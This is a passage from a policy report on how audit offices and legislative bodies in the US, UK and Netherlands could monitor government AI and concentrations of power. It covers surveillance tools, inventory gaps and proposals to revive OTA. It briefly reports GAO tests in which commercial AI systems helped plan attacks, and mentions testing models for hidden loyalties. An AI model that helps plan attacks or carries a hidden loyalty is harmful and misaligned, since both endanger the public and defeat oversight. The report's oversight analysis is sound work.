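One of them is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir. DHS says the tool extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and officers check the resulting leads before deciding what to do. But 404 Media obtained a user guide that describes a more powerful tool. According to Hendrix, ELITE displays potential deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a score for how reliable the address is. Agents can use the map to choose neighbourhoods for raids. An officer might therefore approve every arrest and still have little influence over whom the agency looks for.

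Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls DHS's human-review defence a fallacy in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). She is right that a person's involvement does not show that the person decided independently. But DHS also has a point, since officers have always searched databases for addresses and nobody would say that the database decided to arrest someone. The best evidence would be how often officers reject ELITE's leads and how long they spend checking them. Human review is a formality if officers accept nearly all the leads after a few seconds.

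Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that a simpler test would be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. This would close the loophole for tools like ELITE, but agencies would also have to document many harmless systems. The extra work may be reasonable in immigration and policing, where a mistake can put someone in detention.

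The label also shows a weakness in compliance audits. OMB writes the definition and agencies apply it, so the executive branch largely decides which violations GAO can find. OMB's 2024 memo explicitly required agencies to check whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, but the 2025 replacement does not repeat that requirement, according to EconoTimes. An agency that never ran such a check could now look more compliant without changing anything.

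Agencies can loosen their own rules too. Under a DHS policy that took effect in September 2026, the chief AI officer can waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on particular uses of AI. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide rules, according to the policy language quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. To avoid relying entirely on an agency's rules, GAO can use its own criteria, as it did in the cybersecurity audit.

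DHS's inspector general, an auditor inside the department, compared the department's public AI inventory with its internal one and found 66 AI uses that the department had excluded without formal justification. Outsiders could not have seen these omissions. GAO could make the same comparison at every large agency, but only if the agencies gave it their internal inventories.

### The United Kingdom

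Britain's NAO began by surveying 89 public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, published in March 2024, and 87 responded. Of those, 37 percent had deployed AI, typically in one or two uses, and 70 percent were piloting or planning it. The NAO also examined the government's strategy for adopting AI, who was responsible for it, and whether departments had the skills and data they needed.

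A survey can cover most of central government quickly, but the auditors rely on officials knowing what their organisation uses. The IRS audit shows why that is risky, since GAO found the missing criminal-investigation tools only because it looked beyond the list. The British figures date from autumn 2023, so they are now mainly useful as a baseline for measuring change.

The Public Accounts Committee's follow-up report in March 2025 was mostly about obstacles to adopting AI. It warned of poor data, a shortage of digital staff and outdated IT, which made up an estimated 28 percent of central government systems in 2024. These are legitimate concerns for a committee that oversees spending, but fixing them all could also make it easier for a government to concentrate power, because its AI would work better and reach more of its records.

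The committee also criticised departments for publishing too little under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the closest British equivalent to the US inventories. In each record, a public body explains what a tool does, who is responsible for it, how officials use its output and what risks it poses. The committee counted 33 records in January 2025, and departments have published more since.

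The British standard is broader than the American "principal basis" test. It covers tools that deal directly with the public and tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. A British version of ELITE would probably need a record even if an officer made every final decision, unless an exemption applied, such as those for law enforcement or national security. Despite the better definition, the British list had only 33 records and was not yet comprehensive.

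Audits of departments' accounts occasionally reveal more about a specific system. In 2023 the NAO reported on software that the Department for Work and Pensions used to flag possible fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. The department had only a limited ability to test whether the software treated some groups unfairly. The auditors examined this software because benefit fraud costs a great deal of money, so they might not have noticed a system where less money was at stake.

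### Which signs of concentrated power auditors can detect

The audits have been most useful for finding systems that agencies had not disclosed. They have produced much less evidence on the other signs of concentrated power that a monitor would look for.

| Sign | What auditors have found | What they have not measured |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outsiders cannot inspect | The IRS kept 65 uses off the public list and omitted others even from its internal list; DHS excluded 66 without formal justification | Systems that agencies have disclosed to nobody |
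| Decisions without real human approval | Gaps in agencies' safeguards and records | How many decisions officers review, for how long, and how often they disagree with the AI |
| Surveillance that needs fewer officers | The existence and purpose of some surveillance tools | How many people each tool covers and how many officers it requires |
| Control by a few officials | Who had access to some government data systems, in the DOGE audits | Who can change an AI system's instructions or switch off its logs |

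The first sign is easiest for auditors to identify because a missing entry usually breaks a written rule. But an agency may break no rule when it doubles the number of people it scans, or when its officers stop questioning the software's suggestions. GAO could still report these changes, but it would need to measure them over several years and explain why they matter even if the agency is complying with the law.

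Value-for-money audits may encourage centralisation. GAO criticised the IRS because nobody was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency, and recommended a more strategic approach. This could prevent duplication and help the IRS drop projects that do not work, but it could also give a few senior officials control over systems that separate units used to run. Auditors who recommend central management should therefore also ask who could overrule those officials.

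Much of this gap comes from the questions members of Congress have asked. In the IRS audit, GAO set out to examine how the agency used AI, how good its inventory was and how it managed its investments, but not to count how many criminal investigations began with an AI-generated lead. GAO's auditors have already examined account permissions and system logs at the Treasury, so they could ask DHS for ELITE's logs and the names of the officials who can change its settings. If DHS refused, Congress would know that the department would not provide evidence for its claim that officers make the decisions.

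## Whether audit offices can judge AI systems

If DHS handed over ELITE's logs, GAO would still need people who could tell from them whether officers really make the decisions. The fourth premise in the case for a legislative body is that auditors can understand what they are looking at. Monitoring government AI requires three kinds of expertise, and an organisation can have one without the others:

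- Model testing: giving a model tasks to measure what it can do, or examining its inner workings for hidden behaviour.
- System auditing: examining how an agency uses the model, including the data it feeds in, the errors that result, the checks officers make and what the logs record.
- Judging power: working out whether the use lets some officials act without the consent of people who could previously have refused, or puts them beyond the reach of courts and legislators.

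For ELITE, a model tester would measure how often the tool gets a person's address wrong. A system auditor would check how often officers notice the errors. Someone judging the power the tool gives would ask how many people a team of officers could find before they had it, how many they can find now, and who chooses which neighbourhoods they search.

| Expertise | GAO and the NAO | CAISI and the AI Security Institute |
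|---|---|---|
| Model testing | A few small tests at GAO | Their main work |
| System auditing | Long experience with records, access and controls, but less with error rates and human review | The skills to measure errors, but no general right to agency records |
| Judging power | Lawyers and experts on government programmes, but no agreed method | No clear remit |

### The Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch equivalent of the NAO, has audited government algorithms every year since 2022. Its audit framework comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), which found that the government recognised the importance of privacy but paid little attention to ethics. The framework covers governance, privacy, the data and the model, ethics, and general IT controls such as access rights. In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence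 in the Dutch Government*, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who work at the Court, describe its method:

1. Auditors read the agency's documents, interview its staff and rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective.
2. They rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard means high risk, unless the context or another measure reduces it.
3. They decide whether the algorithm meets the framework's requirements.
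4. If it does not, they decide whether to record a shortcoming against the minister.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined algorithms then in use at nine organisations. The selection criteria were a large effect on citizens or businesses, a high risk of irresponsible use, and a range of policy areas. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. According to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), one decides whether drivers are medically fit, one matches traffic fines to number plates, and one checks benefit payments.

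The other six had problems. The police did not check their crime-prediction system for bias. The migration directorate and the national identity office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office also could not verify for itself that its software assessed passport photos correctly, which could lead to discrimination.

Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The Court treated this as a security risk. It also matters for the concentration of power, because an agency that cannot list the people with access cannot show how many officials control the system. Auditors can find such gaps with routine IT checks, without knowing anything about machine learning.

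Auditors could also have tested the police system with fairly simple statistics. According to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the software divided each police area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted crimes of a certain type over 12 weeks and known suspects who lived nearby. It then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the probability of another incident.

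An auditor with some training in statistics could rerun that calculation. Checking it for bias would be harder, because the data come from police records, and police tend to record more crime where they patrol more. The auditor could compare the predictions with a survey of crime victims, which does not depend on those records. The police stopped using the system in December 2025, after one of their own evaluations.

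Later Dutch audits have covered more systems and found similar gaps. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems, and had published only 5 percent of them in the public register. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. American agencies have a similar incentive when a label exempts them from safeguards.

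In 2026 the Court audited iTrechter, a police system that works with profiles, meaning sets of characteristics to look for. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which uses the Court's Dutch name, contains its answers to questions from members of parliament:

- Police used objective information to justify the characteristics in the profiles that the Court examined, but took no measures against indirect discrimination, where a neutral characteristic puts one group at a disadvantage.
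- They had not carried out a data protection assessment, although a public prosecutor reviewed their reasons for using each profile.
- For about half the profiles examined, police did not explicitly explain why they needed the personal data and could not use less intrusive means.
- They could not always demonstrate that the system was secure, because some of the software was outdated.

These findings about a sensitive police system are useful. But the Court did not examine the sensors, such as number-plate cameras, and its answers do not include the number of people the profiles had picked out. A monitor of power would need that figure and the number of officers involved.

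### Documents and recalculation

An audit that relies on documents and interviews can miss an error in the software itself. Dutch probation services used an algorithm with two formulas swapped, so it never accurately predicted the risk of reoffending. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) reports that inspectors recalculated the results and found that the algorithm had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of cases. The inspectorate belongs to the justice ministry, so an executive body carried out this deeper test.

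National auditors have guidance on how to do such tests. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* because public auditors had little to work from. Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, combines that paper with the Dutch framework in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which dates the paper to 2020 and its update to 2023. The Norwegian framework's questions include whether an agency assesses an algorithm's risks at fixed intervals, and whether it has considered the preparation of the data and the surrounding IT systems.

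The five offices drew on research, pilot audits of AI and their experience with ordinary software, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. They provided a catalogue of risks, test methods and a spreadsheet to guide auditors. The summary in the AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* says readers need some knowledge of quantitative methods but not expert knowledge of machine learning.

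That level of knowledge is enough to test whether officials actually review a system's recommendations. Suppose an immigration agency says that officers review every detention its software recommends. An auditor draws 300 of these cases at random from the logs and finds that officers rejected none. If officers usually rejected 1 in 100, a sample this size would contain no rejections only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so the true rejection rate is probably below 1 percent.

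This could mean that the software is excellent or that officers have stopped checking. To find out which, the auditor could ask experienced officers from another office to decide the same 300 cases without seeing the recommendations. If they would have released 30 of the people, the original review was probably a formality. Getting complete logs would be harder than doing the statistics, which would be easy for any large audit office.

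### GAO's technical capacity

More than 100 of GAO's nearly 3,000 staff work in its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. Some members of Congress want to make the team permanent by law.

That team led the work on GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, a good example of a technology assessment, published on 20 November 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity* lists the assessment's questions: how AI has changed what attackers can do, how it helps defenders, what difficulties defenders face, and which policies might help.

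GAO took its examples of attacks from industry reports. In one, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to get into poorly protected devices. GAO found that defenders struggle to test AI security tools and lack data and guidance on using them. Its policy options include expanding test environments for AI.

GAO investigators also tested the safeguards of four commercial AI systems in spring 2026, although GAO agreed that there were too few trials for statistical significance or comparisons, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

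GAO's *AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, is mostly about the office's own use of AI. GAO rated its progress in five areas. It rated its data and infrastructure "foundational", the lowest level, and its governance, choice of AI projects, workforce and monitoring "developing". None was rated "advanced", the top level. GAO needs many of the same skills to use AI and to audit it, although an office can be slow to adopt AI and still audit it well. Its training centre is still developing AI courses, which are meant to include methods for auditing other agencies' AI. Staff who work on such audits also share what they learn through a group that GAO set up in 2023.

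GAO's Innovation Lab has a separate, secure space where staff experiment with AI tools. If an agency and its supplier provided a copy of the agency's software, the lab could also run it on test cases. GAO's strategy describes the lab as a place to develop tools for GAO's own work and does not include a plan for such tests.

GAO still lists its 2021 accountability framework as its source of audit criteria. It released another framework in May 2026, but that one compares American AI with other countries' (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Unveils Framework to Assess AI Competitiveness*). The 2021 framework predates ChatGPT. Its questions about data and monitoring are still useful, but an agency that buys a general chatbot may not know what data the developer trained it on, and can change the chatbot's behaviour by rewriting a few sentences of instructions. GAO could add questions about who may rewrite these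 instructions and whether the agency keeps the old versions.

GAO plans to make it easier to recruit specialists in AI, data science and cybersecurity who could do this work, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Targets AI, Cybersecurity Oversight in New Strategic Plan*, which covers the agency's plan for 2027 to 2032. But departures have badly weakened its IT unit. Jennifer Franks, GAO's acting chief technology officer, said in October that it no longer had all the resources it used to have, according to FedScoop's *GAO cyber chief eyes workforce investments as watchdog does more with less*. The IT unit supports GAO's own systems, so these losses do not directly shrink the audit teams, but they could make it harder for GAO to store and analyse millions of log entries securely.

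### The NAO's timetable

The National Audit Office (NAO) has a more explicit plan for auditing government AI, but a slow one. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) provides for a few case studies in 2026 and 2027, and consistent methods in priority audits between 2027 and 2029. AI would become a routine part of audit work only between 2030 and 2035. A working group will first consider which skills and methods auditors need, and the NAO will then revise its workforce plans.

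The caution was easier to justify a few years ago. The National Audit Office (NAO) said in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, which introduced the joint white paper, that it was not finding many examples of machine learning in government decisions. By autumn 2023, more than a third of the public bodies in its survey had deployed AI. A department could hand many of its decisions to software before the NAO routinely audits such systems, although the NAO can choose to examine any of them sooner.

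The NAO also encourages departments to check themselves, and has written a guide for the audit and risk committees that oversee controls inside public bodies. *Governing AI in a fast changing world* (Gallagher, 2026) summarises the guide's questions under nine headings: innovation, strategy, leadership and skills, data, security, pilots, scaling, guardrails, and workforce and culture. The questions include who is accountable for using AI safely and when the organisation would stop a pilot.

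These are sensible questions, but Gallagher, who directs the NAO's digital insights team, includes none about who can change a system's instructions or whether an official could refuse to carry out an improper instruction. The NAO could add questions on both. It also plans to begin talks with Parliament in 2027–28 about how AI affects its role and remit. Those talks would be a good time to propose a duty to report on who controls government AI.

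### What executive testers can add

Neither audit office can match the executive institutes at model testing. By 2025 the AI Security Institute had priority access to national supercomputers and more than 100 technical staff, roughly as many people as GAO has for all of science and technology. CAISI is much smaller but has access to unreleased models, which GAO lacks.

US government testers may soon get more access to AI models. In June 2026, President Trump ordered three departments to develop classified tests of AI's cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to advanced models. Representative Andy Ogles described the order at a hearing transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

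More access alone will not enable auditors to judge every AI system. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure them, and that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate them. An auditor who relied on an institute's results would face the same uncertainty.

A monitor would need model testers to look for secret loyalties in an AI system. It would need them much less to find out how many benefit decisions an official had approved, because auditors who can analyse records would be more useful for that than researchers who study the inside of a model.

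### Hiring or borrowing testers

Audit offices can use experts they do not employ. GAO could hire a few model testers, pay a university to run tests, or borrow staff from CAISI. The AI Security Institute has also made its testing software, Inspect, freely available, so auditors could use some of the same tools.

Pay makes it hard to build a large testing team, but an audit office probably needs only a few testers, enough to specify a test and recognise a bad one. It can train a larger number of its existing staff to analyse logs and error rates. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen found that no single specialist in their audits had a complete view, so a few testers working with lawyers, privacy experts and IT auditors may achieve more than a separate laboratory.

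Borrowed testers may not be independent. A CAISI employee who helped GAO criticise the president's use of AI would later return to a department that the president controls. University researchers may depend on AI developers for funding or computing power. GAO could reduce both risks by having two separate teams run important tests and by publishing their methods where security allows.

Security clearances would be a bigger obstacle in intelligence and military work, where a newly hired tester might wait months to get one. If the executive's best tests were classified, GAO might also be unable to publish what it learned from them.

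The speed at which AI changes is a problem for every monitor. GAO took nearly two years to audit the IRS's AI, and an agency can replace a model several times in that period. The cybersecurity assessment took about six months, judging by its listed start date of May 2026. A test of one model is soon out of date, whereas yearly figures on how often officers reject an AI's recommendations remain comparable when the model changes.

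AI agents could make even those figures misleading. An officer might approve one instruction, and the software might then take hundreds of steps, such as searching records, choosing people to investigate and sending them letters. If the auditor counts only the first approval, the whole operation appears to be under human control. A better method would be to count each step that affects a person and record whether an official could have stopped it.

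Auditors who do not understand AI systems could do harm by approving them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that inadequate audits give false assurance and can excuse the harms they were meant to prevent. If GAO checked that an agency had a policy on human review but never examined a case, the agency could cite the audit as evidence that its officers were in control. An auditor who lacks the skills to test that claim should say so in the report.

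### Who can judge the effect on power

Audit offices have little practice in judging whether AI concentrates power. The Dutch framework includes ethics, and the NAO intends to look at bias, transparency and accountability, but neither the framework nor the NAO's planned work is designed to measure whether a few officials have gained control. GAO often reports its success in money. According to MeriTalk, it calculated that its work produced $62.5 billion in financial benefits in fiscal year 2026. But discovering that a minister's office can secretly change a benefit system's instructions might not save any money.

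GAO has experience with one question about presidential power, because it tells Congress when it believes a president has unlawfully withheld money that Congress approved. FedScoop reports that the White House has rejected these opinions, but GAO's lawyers can at least compare the president's actions with a statute.

Congress would have to set a similar standard for AI. It could require agencies to record every change to a system's instructions, and forbid anyone outside the agency from changing them without telling the relevant committees. Auditors could then check the logs for compliance. They would still need constitutional lawyers, former inspectors general and people who have run the programmes to advise them on what the law had missed. GAO already employs lawyers and programme experts, and could probably hire more at salaries that would not attract an AI researcher.

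## Technology assessment offices and parliamentary science offices

Technology assessments could help decide what a monitor of government AI should measure. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced them for the US Congress until 1995, and several European parliaments have offices that do similar work today.

OTA had the kind of expertise that the fourth premise requires. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said in 1995 that 58 percent of its staff had doctorates, compared with 4 percent at GAO, as Duffany (2025) recounts in *Bring back the OTA*. But scientists can judge an agency's AI only if they can find out how the agency uses it, and most assessment offices have little power to make agencies disclose this.

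### How OTA worked

In the early 1970s Congress depended on the executive branch for much of its technical advice. The agencies that proposed new technologies also supplied the experts who testified about them. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The Congressional Research Service (CRS) quotes him in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, its history of the office (OTA).

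The U.S. Congress set up its own office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, with three members of each party from each chamber, made OTA's policies. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for six years and could dismiss them early. The president, who nominates the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had no part in either decision.

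A typical study went through these steps:

1. A committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board asked for the study. A chair could act for the committee's ranking member, but a ranking member could not start a study alone.
2. OTA recruited a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject.
3. Staff and contractors gathered evidence, some of it from federal agencies.
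4. The panel and other reviewers commented on a draft.
5. OTA gave Congress a report that set out several policy options and did not choose between them.

The Act required OTA to identify alternatives and compare their effects. The board could issue a recommendation only if a majority of its members agreed. A report without recommendations is harder to dismiss as partisan. For example, OTA could have described what happens when a department stops requiring officers to approve benefit decisions, listed ways to limit the risks, and left members of Congress to decide whether the savings justified the risks.

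OTA had stronger powers to obtain information than its reputation as a research office suggests. Agencies had to give it the information, statistics and technical help it requested. Its board could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Since six of the board's 12 voting members came from each party, a subpoena needed at least one vote from the president's party. The Act set out no steps for enforcing a request in court, whereas section 716 does so for GAO.

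The Act barred OTA from operating "any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities", which could limit how a revived OTA tested AI. It could probably run an agency's software on its own computers, but a dedicated laboratory for testing models might break the rule. OTA could pay a university to run the tests instead.

OTA always relied heavily on outsiders. Congress capped its staff at 143 for most of its last decade, so contractors did much of the work. Its budget in its last full year was $21.3 million. Over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service.

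### A study of government surveillance

In the mid-1980s, a Democratic-controlled House Judiciary subcommittee and the Republican-controlled Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine how the government used information technology and what this meant for civil liberties. One result was OTA's *Federal Government Information Technology* (1985), on electronic surveillance.

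The political scientist Theodore Lowi chaired its 20-member advisory panel, which included computer industry executives, privacy scholars and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. OTA also held a workshop where officials from the FBI, the Customs Service and the Justice Department met some of their critics. Justice Department officials reviewed the draft.

OTA sent a questionnaire to every major component of the 13 cabinet departments and to 20 independent agencies. It excluded the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency because the study was unclassified. Of the 142 components that responded, 35 used or planned to use surveillance technology. Closed-circuit television was the most common, at 29 components. Six reported monitoring or intercepting email, and four reported pattern recognition systems.

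The questionnaire also revealed 85 computerised record systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence. Together they held about 288 million records on 114 million people, although OTA did not know how many people appeared more than once. A monitor of government AI would want a similar figure for automated surveillance, but GAO's audits of AI inventories have not produced one.

When OTA asked about the completeness and accuracy of the records, none of the 85 system operators provided statistics, and most did not keep any. OTA could report this gap, but it did not sample the files to estimate the error rate, which an auditor with access might have done.

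The report found that existing law gave little or no protection to email at most stages between sender and recipient. It was also unclear how far the law protected digital and mobile phone calls. Congress could leave these questions to courts and agencies, or it could:

- extend the wiretap law to all phone calls, data transmissions and email;
- apply similar or stricter rules to video surveillance;
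- require congressional approval for particular uses of databases in surveillance;
- create a data protection board to oversee such databases.

When the report came out in October 1985, Congress already had bills on electronic privacy before it. Representative Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired the subcommittee that had requested the report, and Senator Patrick Leahy had each introduced one on the same day in September. Kastenmeier said the report showed that the law had broken down and that Congress had to repair it.

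His subcommittee held more hearings that autumn and in early 1986. IP Mall, a legal archive, lists OTA's study among the documents in the law's legislative history. The list of bills in the Department of Justice's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)* shows that the House received a new version in June. The House passed it that month, and Congress finished work on it in October.

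The law protected email, other data transmissions and cellular calls, roughly as OTA had suggested in its first proposal for reform. It did not extend the wiretap rules to silent video, and Congress did not create the data protection board. OTA's evidence probably helped the bill's supporters, but they had wanted a new law before they read the report. Congress was less willing to adopt the options that would have put the government's own databases under continuing supervision.

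### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government. The next year, Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). People who worked with the office still disagree about why. The usual explanations are duplication, budget politics, partisanship and slow reports.

The main argument against OTA at the time was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the House spending bill, conceded that OTA "has done a good job" but said that GAO and CRS could do the same work. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, had already passed on similar complaints from colleagues in 1979.

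Later events suggest that the charge of duplication was mostly wrong. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002, and had produced only 16 by 2019. Congress asked the National Academies for more studies, but soon returned to its earlier level of requests. OTA's total of 750 includes many short papers, so a direct comparison with GAO would exaggerate the gap. Still, if other bodies had been doing the same work, Congress would not have had to build up a replacement from 2001.

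Members who wanted to cut spending had a reason to start with Congress's own budget. OTA accounted for less than 1 percent of that budget, according to Duffany, so closing the office saved little money but let them say they had eliminated an entire agency. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote soon afterwards that the office was small and had got "lost in the dust" of the rush to downsize.

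Congress's rejection of a Republican compromise supports this view. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving OTA's work to CRS, with about a third less money and 50 fewer jobs. The Senate Appropriations Committee noted that the House had adopted a transfer, but objected that a merger would harm CRS. Congress then closed OTA without the transfer, although the compromise would have cost only about $15 million a year.

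The evidence of partisanship is more mixed. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of favouring the views of Senator Ted Kennedy. OTA's work on President Reagan's plan to defend the country from ballistic missiles later angered many conservatives. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan and claimed that an OTA study had disclosed highly sensitive information. But in the same paper Heritage praised OTA's independence and quality control. OTA's director sent the disputed study to three reviewers, who advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage considered the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence.

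OTA also had Republican defenders, including Grassley, who had served on its board since 1987. According to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, a 1993 study by two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. The study predates the 1994 election, so it does not include the views of the Republicans first elected that year.

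OTA's balanced board did not fully protect it, partly because many of the requests came from committee chairs. Until the 1994 election, Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence and the Senate for most of it, so they had chaired most of the committees. Republicans could therefore see OTA as working mainly on Democrats' questions, despite its balanced board.

Supporters and critics both complained that OTA was slow. Some studies took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. But the surveillance study came out a year before the privacy law passed. In a 1990 survey, half of congressional staff called OTA very useful and none called it useless, so slowness alone probably did not cause its closure.

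The drive to cut spending best explains why OTA closed in 1995 and not earlier. Disputes over missile defence probably lost it some of the Republican votes that could have saved it. A monitor of government AI would be at greater risk of closure, because it would regularly publish findings about the president's conduct, while OTA mostly studied technologies.

### Attempts to revive OTA

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act. The *2024 U.S. Code* (U.S. Congress, 2024) still includes the board's subpoena power, although there has been no board since 1995. Congress could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council.

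It has come close only once, in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill with $6 million for OTA. The final law left the money out. That year Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the OTA Improvement and Enhancement Act to rename the office and update its duties. Duffany counts 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican. The House and Senate versions died in committee, according to MeriTalk. Takano reintroduced the bill in each of the next two Congresses, with 31 co-sponsors and then 11.

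In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked the subcommittee that funds Congress for $6 million to restart OTA. They argued that the office would help Congress write policy on subjects such as face recognition. In September, GAO responded to such arguments by pointing to its own science and technology team, which had published nearly 40 technology assessments since 2019.

Takano and Representative Sean Casten had already answered that point in a 2019 article, quoted in AIP's *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*: "CRS summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates." The distinction describes the two traditions fairly but is too simple, since GAO now looks ahead as well.

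The latest bill, H.R. 10946, came on 29 October 2026. Takano's co-sponsors include Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who also wants to make CAISI permanent. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes several changes that respond to old complaints:

- The office would have to answer requests for technical help within 14 days.
- Individual members could make these requests without the board's approval.
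- The board would have to balance formal assessments between the parties as far as practicable.
- The director would report each year on how many requests came from each party and how many the office had completed.
- The office would have to publish its finished assessments.

The bill specifies no funding, and Takano introduced it with only about two months left on the congressional calendar, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, he will have to reintroduce it.

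His chances may then improve. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a select committee on AI to protect their own committees' authority. They may object less to a technology office because it would not take over their bills. The office would still need Republicans willing to serve on its board and defend it.

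### A new OTA, a GAO unit or an adviser

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to study biotechnology's effects on national security, has drafted two other proposals. One would write GAO's science and technology team into law, and the other would create a science adviser for Congress. Both would cover AI and other technologies as well as biotechnology. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor them.

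| | New OTA (H.R. 10946) | Permanent GAO unit (Tech FUTURES) | Congressional adviser (Tech CONNECT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A board with members from both parties and chambers | A director whom the Comptroller General appoints after consulting committees | An adviser whom the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore appoint |
| Who can ask for help | Members and committees; the board approves major assessments | Members and committees | Members and committees |
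| Access to agency information | Probably the powers in the 1972 Act, which the bill would amend | GAO's existing rights | Agencies must disclose what the adviser requests unless the law forbids it |
| Funding | None specified | $13.4 million a year for ten years | None specified |
| Status | Introduced in October 2026 | Seeking sponsors in July 2026 | Seeking sponsors in July 2026 |

The GAO unit would be the most useful of the three for monitoring government AI, because its staff could work with auditors who have a legal right to records. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would also promise the unit "complete research independence", let it hire AI experts outside the usual civil service rules, and require it to look for important trends. Members could ask it to check a technology assessment the president had sent to Congress.

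But the Comptroller General would still appoint the unit's director and approve its budget request, so a head of GAO who disliked its findings could make its work difficult. The unit would also suffer from any cuts to GAO as a whole. In June 2025 Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, warned that cuts the House was considering would force GAO to invest less in science and technology. A separate OTA would avoid both problems, but Congress can easily stop funding a small office, as it did with the original OTA.

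The adviser looks least suitable. Under the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), congressional committees would recommend three candidates from CRS and three from GAO's science team. Either chamber could later dismiss the adviser by passing a resolution. This would keep the president out of the process, but a bare majority in one chamber could remove an adviser who embarrassed the president.

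The adviser's duties also have little to do with monitoring. They include helping committees recruit experts, keeping a database of science fellowships, and arranging monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders. Transformer reports that briefings from AI companies already fill some of the gaps in Congress's knowledge, and that these briefings tend to reflect the companies' interests. An adviser could arrange for independent experts to respond to the companies, but the draft does not require it.

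Congress could adopt more than one model. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, favoured both a larger GAO unit and a new OTA, each developing its own specialities. For government AI, OTA could study how a technology might change officials' power, while GAO examined what agencies had done with it. None of the three proposals gives anyone a continuing duty to examine what agencies have done with AI.

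### Parliamentary science offices in Europe

European offices differ mainly in who writes the reports. The UK's POST has a small staff of advisers, who work with doctoral students on short fellowships. A board of mostly MPs and peers, with some outside scientists, oversees it. POST is best known for its briefings of about four pages, and it published one on the policy implications of AI in January 2024. Such a briefing can help an MP question a minister, but it is not an investigation of a particular department.

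Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB) is closer to the old OTA. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs it under contract with a small team of researchers. The parliament's research committee chooses the subjects, and members from the different parties follow the work. TAB has studied discrimination by algorithms and autonomous weapons, and it published a study of ChatGPT in 2023, within months of the chatbot's release. Working for the institute protects TAB's staff from day-to-day politics, but they have no authority over ministries.

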